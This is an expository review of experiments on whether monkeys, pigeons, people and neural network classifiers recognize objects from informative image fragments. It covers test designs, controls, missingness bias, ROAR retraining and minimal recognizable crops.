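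Experiment 3 shows that poor visibility can easily keep a viewer from using information that a program finds in the pixels. It used three new classes and smaller fragments, 20 pixels square. The monkeys did worse when these fragments appeared five degrees from the center of gaze than when they looked straight at them. Enlarging the fragments to compensate for weaker acuity away from the center removed the difference. The larger fragments in the first two experiments were less affected by distance from the center of gaze, and the researchers enlarged them as well, so poor visibility alone probably does not explain the failures. Kromrey and colleagues also mention that the monkeys generally did much worse when tested in a different part of the visual field from the one used in training.

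Another problem with the claim that the monkeys learned only fragments is that the second object in every test trial was whole, so they needed some way to classify whole objects. They might have looked for the fragments they knew, as the authors' account implies, or they might also have known the overall shape. Their failure with Control fragments doesn't show which, because an animal could learn a shape and still be unable to reconstruct it from an unhelpful piece.

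The experiment gives good evidence that the monkeys could use informative fragments, but much weaker evidence about how they stored what they had learned. Two animals are too few to show how much monkeys vary, and Experiment 2 is not a fully independent check because it used the same animals and classes. The paper mentions similar results with other classes but does not show them. A more direct test would use fragments at many levels of information, to see whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply below some level. The published sets leave a wide gap between the best Control fragment in Experiment 2, at 0.68 bits, and the Main fragments, at 0.99 bits.

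All three monkey experiments also concern sufficiency. Kromrey and colleagues report no trials in which they covered a Main fragment and left the rest of the object visible, so the results do not establish that the monkeys relied on these fragments when they saw the whole object. The pigeon study comes a little closer to this question. In *Digital embryos*, pigeons learned to sort two classes of embryos, with 20 objects per class for training and 10 for testing, and they also did well on the new objects. The researchers recorded where on the image each bird pecked, and a simple classifier could predict the object's class from these locations. The birds evidently aimed at particular parts, but those parts may not have determined their choices, because a pigeon could recognize the class by its overall shape and then peck at a prominent bump.

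### Did the monkeys learn the fragments during the test?

The human participants worked without rewards, but monkeys will not do so for long, so Kromrey and colleagues had to keep rewarding correct answers during the test. The monkeys might therefore have learned the right answers from those rewards during the test, having learned nothing about fragments from the whole objects.

In that case, the authors reply, performance should have started near chance and improved, but it was above chance from the beginning and stayed level. However, each point on their graph pools 120 trials from each monkey, so the graph could hide rapid learning at the very start. Their statistics are also inconsistent: the text reports no significant change over the test (p > 0.05), while the graph's caption gives p < 0.05 for the effect of testing block, which would mean that performance did change. The caption presents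 this analysis as agreeing with the main result, so the "<" is probably a misprint.

A better answer comes from a variation with random rewards, which cannot teach a monkey which fragment belongs to which class. Performance was again stable, as long as the test blocks were no longer than 60 trials and were separated by ordinary training. The paper only mentions this result and does not show the data.

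The controls provide another reason to doubt that the monkeys learned from the rewards. Every fragment in Experiment 1 came from class X, so a monkey could have earned a reward on every test trial by answering "same" whenever the second object was an X, without looking at the fragment. A monkey learning from rewards had thousands of trials to discover this rule, which would have worked for the Control and IPControl fragments too. Yet the monkeys stayed at chance with both sets.

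### Fragments under changing light

Kromrey and colleagues lit all their objects from the same direction. Outside the laboratory, a fragment can look very different when the light moves. If the light on a face moves from left to right, the nose's shadow moves from the right cheek to the left, and the pixels around the nose change almost completely. Bart and Hegdé (2012) studied how people recognize objects despite such changes in *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*.

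They considered two kinds of fragment that could help a viewer recognize an object under different lighting. An invariant fragment, such as a hairline, looks much the same in any light. An extended fragment may change a great deal, but the viewer has learned how it looks under each kind of lighting and so can still recognize it. Extended fragments can come from any part of an object, not just the stable parts, but they require the viewer to learn more.

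Five adults learned to recognize individual embryos from a family of 50, each lit from four directions. In each training trial, one embryo appeared in the center of the screen, surrounded by ten images of embryos that were all lit differently from the central one. The participant had to find the central embryo among the ten and then learned whether the answer was correct. The researchers did not mention fragments during the initial training.

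Bart and Hegdé calculated two information scores for each candidate fragment. The first was for a viewer who knew the fragment under a single light and looked for an exact match. The second was for a viewer who knew it under all four lights and used whichever version matched best. The two scores are often both high or both low, so the researchers included some fragments for which they differed. Of the 20 final fragments, five were high on both scores, five were low on both, and ten were high on one and low on the other.

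Participants saw a fragment between two whole embryos and had to say which embryo contained it. The fragment was lit from the bottom left, and the whole embryos were lit from the bottom right. The rest of the fragment's object was faintly visible behind a translucent screen, but it came from a randomly chosen embryo, so it didn't help. Each participant completed 3,000 trials without feedback.

Bart and Hegdé then compared five possible predictors of success. Three measured how much more the fragment resembled the correct embryo than the wrong one, either as displayed, after relighting the embryos to match the fragment, or after relighting the fragment to match the embryos. The other two were the information scores. Only the score for extended fragments contributed statistically significantly to the prediction.

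Participants' success depended on how useful the fragment was for the task they had practiced. If they had mentally relit the whole object, it should have depended instead on how closely the fragment resembled the correct embryo after the change of light. Bart and Hegdé conclude that people compensate for lighting one feature at a time and put more effort into the useful ones. They also point to 49 combinations of fragment and embryos where the difference in resemblance should have been easy to see, but participants were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. In 67 other combinations, the difference was smaller, yet participants were right more than 80 percent of the time.

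This supports piecewise learning in a different way from the monkeys' failures with Control fragments, because performance rose with information across a range of fragments. The evidence is weaker than its p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ suggests. The 500 combinations used only 20 fragments, so the information score had at most 20 different values, but the analysis apparently treated all 500 combinations as separate observations. All five predictors together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in performance, and the score for extended fragments explained only about 8 percent of the variation that the other four left unexplained. Pixel correlation is also a crude measure of how similar images look to a person, and the information score may have captured some of the resemblance that the correlation missed.

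The authors claim only to have shown that people can use extended fragments. They found no sign that people used invariant fragments, but their simulations had predicted that these would be far less useful in this task. People may well use invariant fragments in tasks where they are more useful.

### When people ignore an informative feature

In the experiments with embryos, people and monkeys learned fragments that were useful enough, but people do not always learn informative features. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2021), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and neural networks on new objects with several features, some of which predicted the category better than others. People often ignored clearly visible features that predicted the category well, or even perfectly. They relied on color or overall shape even when another feature was more predictive. When they could not use a global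 feature like these, they failed to learn the task.

By contrast, CNNs always learned the most predictive feature, as did a statistical model designed to make the best possible use of the data. The researchers also tested a CNN that they had first trained to favor shape. They froze its convolutional layers, so training on the new task could change only how the network used the features it already computed. Even this network came to rely on the most predictive feature.

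Malhotra and colleagues chose new objects so that neither people nor networks would have the advantage of experience. This only partly answers a common objection to comparing the two, because adults have still spent a lifetime looking at other things. In the experiments, people neglected predictive features. The proposed explanation is that people prefer features that demand little mental effort and are likely to hold for new objects.

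The objects may explain the contrast with the embryo experiments. Kromrey and colleagues used gray embryos with no surface texture, so color could not distract the monkeys from shape. Their fragments were also pieces of the shape itself. Someone who learns the overall shape of an X object probably also learns something about its individual bumps and hollows, which a fragment test would reveal. Malhotra and colleagues gave people a choice between a global feature and a more predictive alternative, whereas a monkey looking at a complete embryo had no reason to choose. To test whether the preference for shape extends to fragments, an experimenter could breed embryos in which one fragment predicts the class perfectly and the overall shape predicts it only fairly well.

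Learners can also miss features for reasons unrelated to size. *When children fail to learn new categories* reports that children missed the features that defined a category when irrelevant but more conspicuous local features were present. The children learned the defining features once the researchers removed these distractions, so they were able to see and use them.

People therefore seem most likely to fail to use an informative local feature when something more noticeable competes with it, even if the competitor predicts the category less well or not at all. They may also ignore a fragment that helped little in the task they practiced, as participants in the lighting experiment apparently did. Mutual information doesn't measure how noticeable a fragment is, so people can be much more likely to learn one fragment than another with the same score.

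## How is a fragment-only test run on a classifier, and what controls does it need?

The monkey experiments supply most of the design for a test on neural networks. Networks are easier to test in one respect, because the experimenter can freeze their connection strengths so that an image gets the same answer whether it is shown first or last. Monkeys could have learned answers from their rewards during the test, and people can improve with practice. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people on objects broken into pieces of outline, and used ten more participants to check whether the order of the pictures had let people learn during the test.

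### The procedure

Take two classes of objects, X and Y. The test has five steps:

1. Train the network on whole objects, and measure its whole-image accuracy on objects it was not trained on.
2. Freeze the network.
3. Choose fragments that carry a lot of information about X versus Y.
4. Show the network each fragment alone, at its original place and scale, with uniform gray over the rest of the image.
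5. Do the same with matched control fragments, and compare the two scores.

To find out whether a network learns to use fragments incidentally, the experimenter has to train it without random crops. Kromrey and colleagues trained their monkeys only on fully visible objects, but networks trained on ImageNet often train on partial ones. A common training recipe cuts a random part out of each photograph and enlarges it to full size, so the network may have to label a dog from half its head. If such a network passes a fragment-only test, it may have learned to use fragments because training required it.

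The fragments should also come from objects that the network did not see in training. Kromrey and colleagues cut theirs from the same collection of images that the monkeys trained on. A large network can memorize training images and might then recognize one of them from a single piece. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing fragments from the training set, finding the region that best matches each fragment in images of new objects, and showing the network those regions.

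A fragment's original scale matters because a network's filters respond to patterns of a certain size. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* describes a search that tested every square region of an image, but enlarged each region to the network's full input size. A network could succeed or fail on an eye that fills the whole image because of the enlargement alone. The fragment's original position matters most for transformers, which attach a position to every patch.

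Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy with a two-class network. With a network that has ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the experimenter can either count an answer as correct only if the right category scores highest of all, or compare only the scores for X and Y. The second method restores the 50 percent baseline, but it can hide that the highest-scoring category was neither X nor Y, so it is best to report both results.

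### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Same size and contrast | Informative fragments do better because they have more pixels or a stronger pattern |
| Same visual interest | Control fragments fail because they are almost blank |
| Equal numbers of fragments from X and Y | The network answers "X" to everything |
| A blank gray field | The gray surround produces the answer |
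| Crossed control: useless for X versus Y, useful for X versus Z | Control fragments fail because no network could use them in this form |

Selecting pairs of fragments that already match in contrast is better than adjusting their pixels, because adjustment adds another kind of input that the network was not trained on. The two fragments in each pair should also contain similar amounts of the object's outline, because informative fragments may often lie on the outline, where part of the fragment is plain background and blends into the gray.

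Kromrey and colleagues took all their fragments in each experiment from one class. This was acceptable with monkeys because each monkey compared the fragment with a second object, and a monkey that always answered "same" would have been right half the time. But a network labels the fragment directly, so if every fragment comes from class X, a network that always answers "X" scores 100 percent. Fragments from a second class, Y, reveal this bias. If a network labels 91 percent of the X fragments and 89 percent of the Y fragments "X", it is right on 91 percent of the first set and 11 percent of the second. Its average is 51 percent, which is no better than guessing.

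The blank field shows where such a bias comes from. If the classifier gives X a score of 0.8 on uniform gray alone, a fragment that also gets 0.8 for X has added nothing. The experimenter should judge each fragment by how much it changes the score from the blank field's. To check whether the edges of the window affect the answer, the experimenter can use a second blank with a flat patch of slightly different gray where the fragment would be.

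The crossed control takes the most work. Kromrey and colleagues discarded every candidate fragment that carried less than 0.7 bits about X versus Z, then chose from the rest those with the least information about X versus Y. By this calculation, the fragments were useful for telling X from Z, but the monkeys had no training on that task during the experiment. They learned it for Experiment 2, but the researchers then tested them with a new set of fragments. Neither experiment therefore showed that a monkey could use the original control fragments for any task.

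With networks, the experimenter can check this by training a second network of the same design on X versus Z. If it scores 90 percent on the control fragments, they are large and detailed enough for a network of this kind to use, even when the rest of the image is gray. The first network's failure on them is then probably not due to poor visibility. Ideally, the second network would also fail to classify the fragments that are informative about X versus Y. Fragments cut from Y need their own crossed control, such as Y versus Z.

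### Two networks with the same accuracy

Suppose an experimenter tests two networks, A and B, with 200 informative and 200 control fragments, half from each class. All the figures are invented.

| | Whole images | Informative fragments | Control fragments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 98% | 91% | 52% | 39 points |
| Network B | 98% | 71% | 69% | 2 points |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

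Network A can classify most objects from a single informative fragment, but it does no better than guessing on the controls. Its control score of 52 percent is consistent with guessing, because a score near 50 percent on 200 fragments has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 39-point difference between the informative fragments and the controls is far too large to be chance. If the crossed control also succeeds, the best explanation is that A learned something specific to the informative fragments.

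Network B does about equally well with informative and control fragments. The margin of error on its 2-point difference is about 9 points, so B might do modestly better with informative fragments, but its advantage would still be far smaller than A's. B scores 69 percent on control fragments, well above chance, so those fragments must contain something it can use. This could be a faint difference in surface texture or shading across the whole object, which the rule used to measure the fragments' information may have ignored.

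B's result also shows how a network can reach 98 percent accuracy even when no single fragment stands out. If a fragment is a fifth as wide as the object, as in the monkey experiments, about 25 of them cover it. A majority vote among 25 independent judgments, each right 70 percent of the time, is right about 98 percent of the time. Neighboring patches of a real object are not independent, so a real network would gain less from combining them. But B may still not need the parts to be in their usual arrangement, and only a test that rearranges them can show whether it does.

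Without the controls, A's score of 91 percent on informative fragments would be weak evidence that it had learned those fragments. A network that uses texture from anywhere in the image might score 91 percent on informative fragments and 90 percent on controls, and a network with a strong bias toward X could score 91 percent if all the fragments came from X. A's score of 52 percent on controls drawn equally from both classes is needed to tell these cases apart.

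One trained network is also a small sample. Training starts from random connection strengths, so two runs with the same training setup can produce somewhat different networks. Testing networks from several runs shows whether the difference comes from the setup or from chance in a single run.

### The objection that a lone fragment is too strange

A small window surrounded by gray is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Suppose a network has 98 percent accuracy on whole images but scores 53 percent on informative fragments and 51 percent on controls. It may need more of the object than one fragment provides, or the gray may have kept it from using a fragment that it would otherwise have used.

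Blacking out parts of an image can severely disrupt a classifier. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into squares 16 pixels wide and blacked some of them out. In one example, a ResNet-50 that had correctly labeled a flatworm instead labeled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Across 10,000 images, the network's labels shifted toward a few unrelated categories such as "maze" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the labels were largely unrelated to the picture. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, so the loss of important parts can't be the main cause of the disruption.

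Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, and it also occurs when the hidden area is a meaningful object. They trained networks to list all the objects in a photograph, then blacked out the people in more than 21,000 pictures. The ResNet-50 was more likely than a transformer to change its answers about the objects still in view.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet image with a constant color. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal images fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

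Neither experiment measures how much a gray surround disrupts a fragment-only test. A random tenth of the pixels is spread over the whole object and preserves a coarse picture of it, whereas a single fragment leaves out most of the parts. A plain field with one window also looks less like a crossword than scattered black squares do, and Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias when the squares were very large. But the test hides far more than a quarter of the image, since a 50-by-50-pixel fragment covers only 5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. It is safest to assume that the disruption could be large and has to be measured for each network.

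The objection is much stronger against a failure than against a success. Informative and control fragments have the same gray around them, so the gray by itself can't explain why network A scored 91 percent on one set and 52 percent on the other. It could only have lowered the informative score. When a network fails on both sets, however, there is no difference to interpret.

The strangeness of a fragment on gray can be a fair part of the test when the question is whether a network is a good model of human vision. Biscione and colleagues include out-of-distribution images among their standard ways of testing networks, and point out that people can identify line drawings the first time they see them. If people also recognize a fragment on gray without practice, a network that can't do so differs from people, whatever the reason. That difference does not help establish which parts the network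 relies on in an ordinary image.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change the fill, but Jain and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 showed much the same bias whether they used the average color of the dataset, a random color for each image, or a random color for each pixel. Blurring the hidden area reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly tell what many completely blurred images showed. In a fragment-only test, a blurred surround would reveal the object's overall shape, so the test would no longer isolate the fragment.

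It is still worth using several fills, because a result that holds for black, gray and noise does not depend on one arbitrary color. Artificial objects reduce the problem. Kromrey and colleagues displayed their digital embryos on a neutral gray background, so large gray areas would at least not be new to a network trained on those images. An experimenter could also place the fragment on an average embryo, halfway between X and Y, so that the image shows a complete object with only one informative part. However, the fragment may not fit its neighbors, and a mismatch at the border is itself unusual.

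Transformers allow a cleaner solution, because a ViT cuts the image into patches and can process any number of them. The experimenter can delete the hidden patches, so the network processes only those that contain the fragment, with no gray pixels. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, it kept its original label even after they removed large parts of the image. When the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Blacking out the squares also caused less bias in the ViT than in the ResNet-50, but deleting them worked better still.

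Deleting the hidden patches works only for vision transformers, and the fragment has to follow the patch grid. A 48-pixel fragment aligned with the grid covers nine of the 196 patches. Even without any gray, nine patches are an unusual input for a network that always received 196 in training. If an experimenter compares a transformer with a CNN, deleting the hidden patches for the transformer but graying them out for the CNN makes the comparison unfair, because a difference in scores may come from the procedures rather than the networks. Testing the transformer on the gray version too shows how much the procedure matters.

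Another approach is to include masked images in training. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out in each training image, and its answers then changed much less when they removed squares during testing. The ViT with deleted patches behaved about the same with or without this training, which supports the view that deletion disrupted it little.

Masked training takes about 20 hours on four graphics processors for the ResNet-50. More seriously for a fragment test, it may create the ability that the experiment is supposed to detect, because training a network to label half-hidden objects strongly favors learning many separate fragments. The informative-versus-control comparison would still show what the retrained network can do, but it would provide little evidence about a network trained on whole objects.

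### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to evaluate heatmaps. ROAR replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with a constant color in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. If the highest-ranked pixels are the important ones, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing random pixels. They trained five networks for each condition and found that several common heatmap methods did no better than a random ranking.

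An experimenter could apply the same method to fragments by removing the informative ones from all the images and training a new network on the result. The altered images would then match the network's training data. But the experiment is meant to explain the original network, and this one is different, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If the eyes are missing from every training image, a new network will learn to use mouths. Its high accuracy would show that mouths are enough to learn the task, but the original network may still have relied on eyes.

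An artificial example in the same paper illustrates the gap, though Hooker and colleagues use it to argue for retraining. Each data point consists of 16 numbers:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}.$$

The task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain the signal $z$. All 16 share a much larger disturbance, $\eta$. When the researchers removed the 12 numbers without signal first, a simple linear model that they didn't retrain quickly lost accuracy. A retrained model lost accuracy only once they began removing the informative numbers. They took the first model's early loss as a misleading sign that the 12 numbers were informative.

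The formula suggests instead that the original model did rely on the other 12 numbers. A linear model fitted to such data will generally use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four that contain the signal. The original model lost accuracy because it could no longer make this subtraction, while the retrained model did well because it learned another way to cancel the disturbance. Similarly, a patch of wall in a photograph doesn't show whether an object is a face, but a network might use it to estimate the lighting, which affects how every other part looks. Retraining measures how useful the remaining pixels are to a new learner, not what the original network uses.

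Researchers have since questioned ROAR's scores even for their intended purpose. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several studies that found problems with filling the removed pixels with a fixed value. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered heatmaps without using the network or the data, so the changes could not have added information about how the network classifies images, but the ROAR scores often improved. Song, Cha and Seo attribute this to a bias toward blurry masks, which also affects a variant called Remove-and-Debias (ROAD).

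A likely reason is that nearby pixels resemble one another. If isolated pixels are missing, their neighbors supply most of the same information, but a compact hole can remove an entire part of the object. Informative and control regions in fragment experiments must therefore have the same shape as well as the same area, and their locations should be balanced. If the hole is always on the left in class X and on the right in class Y, a retrained network can learn to tell the classes apart by the hole's position.

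Retraining is useful in a fragment-only test as a check on the controls. The experimenter can train a new network of the same design on the control fragments alone and test it on fragments from new objects. If it scores close to 50 percent, the controls probably contain little that such a network could use. If it reaches 69 percent, network B's score is unsurprising, and the experimenter needs better controls. This check would have been valuable in the second monkey experiment, where the control fragments were still fairly informative.

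### From sufficiency to reliance

Even perfect accuracy on fragments alone shows only that a fragment is sufficient for the classifier to identify the object. The classifier might not use that fragment when the whole object is visible.

A fragment-only test should be paired with a deletion test on whole images. The experimenter covers the informative fragment in one copy of the image and a control region of the same size and shape in another, using the same fill for both. Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 98 to 76 percent when the informative fragment is covered, but only to 95 percent when the control region is covered. The 19-point difference is good evidence that A relies on the informative fragment. If accuracy is 97 percent in both cases, A can classify the images without the fragment, perhaps because other parts provide the same evidence. The experimenter should then check whether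 the score for the right category has dropped even though the label has not changed.

The control deletion is essential because the hole itself can make a network fail, which would wrongly suggest that the missing part mattered.

Jain and colleagues show that a deletion test without a control can badly mislead. They used LIME, a method that ranks regions of an image by switching them on and off and recording how the network's output changes. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed a ResNet-50's answers about as often as removing random ones. Without the random removals for comparison, an experimenter would have concluded that the LIME regions were important. The two kinds of removal did have different effects after masked training, and also in a ViT with deleted patches and no retraining.

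An experimenter can also replace the fragment instead of covering it. With artificial objects, putting the corresponding part of a Y into an X and smoothing the join is fairly easy. The image then resembles the training images except for its unusual combination of parts. If the classifier's label changes to Y, the fragment strongly influences the decision even when the rest of the object is visible. This doesn't quite show that the original fragment is necessary, because the swap adds evidence for Y as well as removing evidence for X. As a control, the experimenter can swap in the same part from another X.

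### Published tests on networks

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, which compares informative fragments with matched uninformative ones, on trained networks, though a comparable study may exist under different terminology. Two of the researchers behind the original fragment experiments, Hegdé and Bart, used digital embryos again in a 2018 study of how people explain their decisions. *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom* discusses at length how hard it is to explain the decisions of deep networks, but its experiments tested only people. Hegdé and Bart trained adults to sort embryos into two categories and asked them to explain each decision in writing. The explanations helped untrained people sort the embryos, and those that pointed to one region of the object helped much more than those that described it as a whole. This suggests that people can put local features into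 words more usefully than global ones, but the experiments didn't test which features a network would learn.

Several other studies include part of the design. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) describes a specialized network that finds the smallest patch from which an image can be categorized correctly. The patches were small and people usually couldn't recognize them, which is evidence that tiny regions can be enough for a network. But the method searches for patches that give the right label, and a search over enough patches will tend to find some that do so by chance. A fragment-only test instead chooses fragments by how informative they are, before the network has classified any of them.

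*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) compares how people and artificial classifiers categorize pieces of images, some selected by other people and the rest by explanation methods. In one experiment, participants judged whether a piece matched a category name. Some names were mismatches, drawn at random from the other categories. Including them guards against people who always answer "yes", much as taking fragments from both classes guards against a network that always answers "X". However, the pieces differ in who or what selected them, not in measured information.

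The most direct evidence linking selected fragments to activity inside a network is a preliminary experiment in *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, which searched for image fragments that could predict the activity of units in the thirteenth layer of VGG-16. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.42 and was statistically significant for 510 of 512 sites. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation, so the fragments missed most of what these units respond to. The experiment did not test whether the network could name an object from one of those fragments.

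## Do networks recognize the smallest crops that people recognize?

In the monkey experiments, a program chose the fragments by measuring how much each one revealed about the category. People can also find useful fragments by trying to name smaller and smaller crops of a photograph until they fail. *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) used this kind of search to find minimal images, also called MIRCs (minimal recognizable configurations), and then gave the resulting crops to computer programs. Most people can name the object in a minimal image, but not if the crop gets slightly smaller or blurrier.

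### How the search works

The researchers started with ten grayscale photographs of different kinds of objects, such as an eagle, a ship or a pair of glasses. From any crop that people could recognize, they made five descendants. Four were crops 20 percent smaller, each taken from a different corner, and the fifth showed the same area at 20 percent lower resolution. New participants tried to name each descendant. If at least half succeeded, the researchers made five more descendants from that one. If all five fell below 50 percent recognition, the parent was a minimal image.

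These steps are small, but a cropped descendant still loses 36 percent of its parent's area if the 20 percent is measured along each side, as later researchers interpreted it.

About 14,000 people together viewed 3,553 crops online. Each person saw one crop from each photograph, with no time limit, and took part only once. A returning participant could have succeeded from memory, because people get much better at interpreting an unrecognizable crop after seeing the full object.

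Ullman and colleagues report that recognition fell by an average of 0.57 between a minimal image and its least recognizable descendant, which could mean a fall from 80 percent of viewers to 23 percent. Taking the worst of five descendants exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some descendants score low by chance. But 14,000 people with ten crops each could have provided up to about 40 judgments per crop, and with samples of that size the exaggeration is at most about 10 percentage points, too little to explain the drop.

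Minimal images are useful because they lack the redundancy of a full photograph, where losing one feature hardly affects recognition. Most viewers can recognize a minimal image, but reducing it further removes detail they need to recognize the crop, though not the whole photograph.

The sharp drop in recognition after a single reduction also means that most viewers lost something they all needed. If each viewer depended on a different detail, every reduction would stop a few more viewers from recognizing the object, and the recognition rate would decline gradually. Ullman and colleagues infer that people have similar visual representations despite their different experience.

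### The computer models of 2016

The researchers tested five kinds of program on the human minimal images. One was a CNN, and another was HMAX, which imitates the stages of the primate visual system. The other three were established computer-vision methods that used hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges in each part of the image.

None of the programs reproduced the drop in human recognition. On crops where human recognition fell by 0.71, the programs' recognition fell by only 0.14 on average, with a spread of 0.24. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on human minimal images still could not recognize the objects in them. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

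This conclusion rests on two findings. First, the programs were bad at naming objects from crops that were enough for people. They failed even after training on crops, which makes it less likely that the problem was simply that small, blurry crops differ from the full photographs a network is trained on. Second, the programs had a much smaller recognition gap than people, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

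One problem with the comparison is how the crops were selected. The human gap of 0.71 is larger than the average drop of 0.57 because Ullman and colleagues averaged only over minimal images that more than 65 percent of people recognized and descendants that fewer than 20 percent recognized. This selection guarantees a gap of at least 0.45 for humans but doesn't guarantee any gap for a program.

### Letting the network choose the crops

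Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of the human viewers. They used BagNet-33 because it can process very small images. It is a version of ResNet-50 whose last convolutional units each have a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels. The search started from a full photograph if the network gave the right category a confidence of at least 0.5. At each step, the search moved to the descendant with the highest confidence, and it stopped when every descendant was below 0.5.

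On its own minimal crops from the photographs of Ullman and colleagues, BagNet-33 had an average gap of 0.99. For the glasses, its confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. Funke and colleagues calculated the gap from the descendant with the highest confidence, which should give a smaller gap than using the one with the lowest.

The choice of crops can produce such different gaps. Suppose people and a network both try to recognize seven crops of an eagle, each smaller than the last.

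| Crop | People who recognize it | Network's confidence in "eagle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 7 (smallest) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A search with people stops at crop 5. Human recognition falls from 0.88 at that crop to 0.15 at the next, a gap of 0.73. The network's confidence is 0.01 for both crops, so its gap is zero. A search with the network stops at crop 3, where the gap is 0.95 for the network and 0.02 for people.

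Recognition drops sharply for both people and the network, but between crops 5 and 6 for people and between crops 3 and 4 for the network. A researcher who tested only crops 5 and 6 would miss the network's drop. The network's gap between those two crops would also be close to zero if it were better than people and still recognized crop 7. A small gap on crops that are minimal for people therefore doesn't mean that the network's recognition declines gradually.

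Funke and colleagues conclude that a network can be just as sensitive as people to small reductions, and that only the minimal features differ. The qualitative result is convincing, but the figure of 0.99 comes from few photographs. One of the ten, of an eye, had no suitable ImageNet category, and BagNet-33 recognized only three of the other nine with enough confidence to start the search. A larger test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 60 percent of which qualified, also found a large gap. The gap changed little when the researchers grouped the categories differently or tried every crop position, not just the corners.

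The network's drop of 0.99 also can't be compared directly with the human drop of 0.71. The human figure is the difference between the shares of people who recognize each crop, while the network's is a change in one network's confidence, and networks are often overconfident. A single person who either names a crop or fails to would have a gap of 1 on their own minimal images. The human result is interesting because so many people fail at the same step. To look for the same agreement among networks, an experimenter could train 40 of them from different random starting points, run the search using the share of networks that label each crop correctly, and see whether most fail at the same step.

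### Crops that change with a single pixel

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix tested whether very small changes to a crop could affect a network's answer. They ran three CNNs (VGG-16, Inception and a ResNet) on every square crop of several sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. They then compared each crop with versions shifted by one pixel or shrunk by two pixels, and called the crop fragile if the change made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct.

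For the ResNet, nearly 8% of crops one-fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side were fragile under at least one small change. About 0.4% were fragile under every possible shrink, which is the closest equivalent to a human minimal image. Among crops four-fifths as wide as the shorter side, which show most of the photograph, almost 2% were fragile.

Some fragile crops are unavoidable. If a network labels one crop correctly and a distant one incorrectly, and the window moves from the first to the second one pixel at a time, the answer has to change at some step. The existence of fragile crops is therefore not evidence that networks are unusual. Their frequency and the size of the change are more informative. In a sample of 40 fragile crops, confidence differed between the two versions by an average of 56 percentage points, so the changes were not just small shifts across a threshold.

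One possible explanation is that networks are sensitive to an object's position. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color images in ten categories. They varied the size of its pooling regions, within which the network keeps each filter's strongest response and discards its location. With small regions, moving a 12-pixel image by one pixel on a black background changed the label in 75 percent of positions. Pooling over the whole image reduced this to 10 percent, but about 65 percent of 12-pixel crops remained fragile. An object moved on a black background stays fully visible, whereas shifting a crop removes a row of pixels at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge. The fragility evidently depends on what enters and leaves the crop as well as on position.

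Enlarging small crops to the network's input size could be another cause. Srivastava and colleagues found the same results with crops that were already 224 pixels wide and needed no resizing. That check can't cover the smallest ImageNet crops, but on CIFAR-10 they also padded small crops with black instead of enlarging them and reached the same conclusions.

Changes to training reduced fragile crops, but many remained. On CIFAR-10, the researchers added crops to the training images and, separately, used regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. Each method helped most with 12-pixel crops, where it reduced fragile crops by more than 12 percent. The most effective single form of regularization was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A network designed to imitate the sharper center and blurrier edges of human vision also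 had fragile crops.

People are much less affected by the changes that disrupt networks. Separate groups of 20 people labeled the 40 sampled crops and their slightly altered versions, and their success rates differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points, compared with a 56-point difference in the networks' confidence. But the researchers chose these crops because a network's answer changed, which is the reverse of the selection problem in the 2016 study. The people also chose from only ten broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat". Nobody has searched for one-pixel changes that affect people, which would take an enormous number of participants. People probably have far fewer fragile crops than these networks, but this experiment didn't measure how many.

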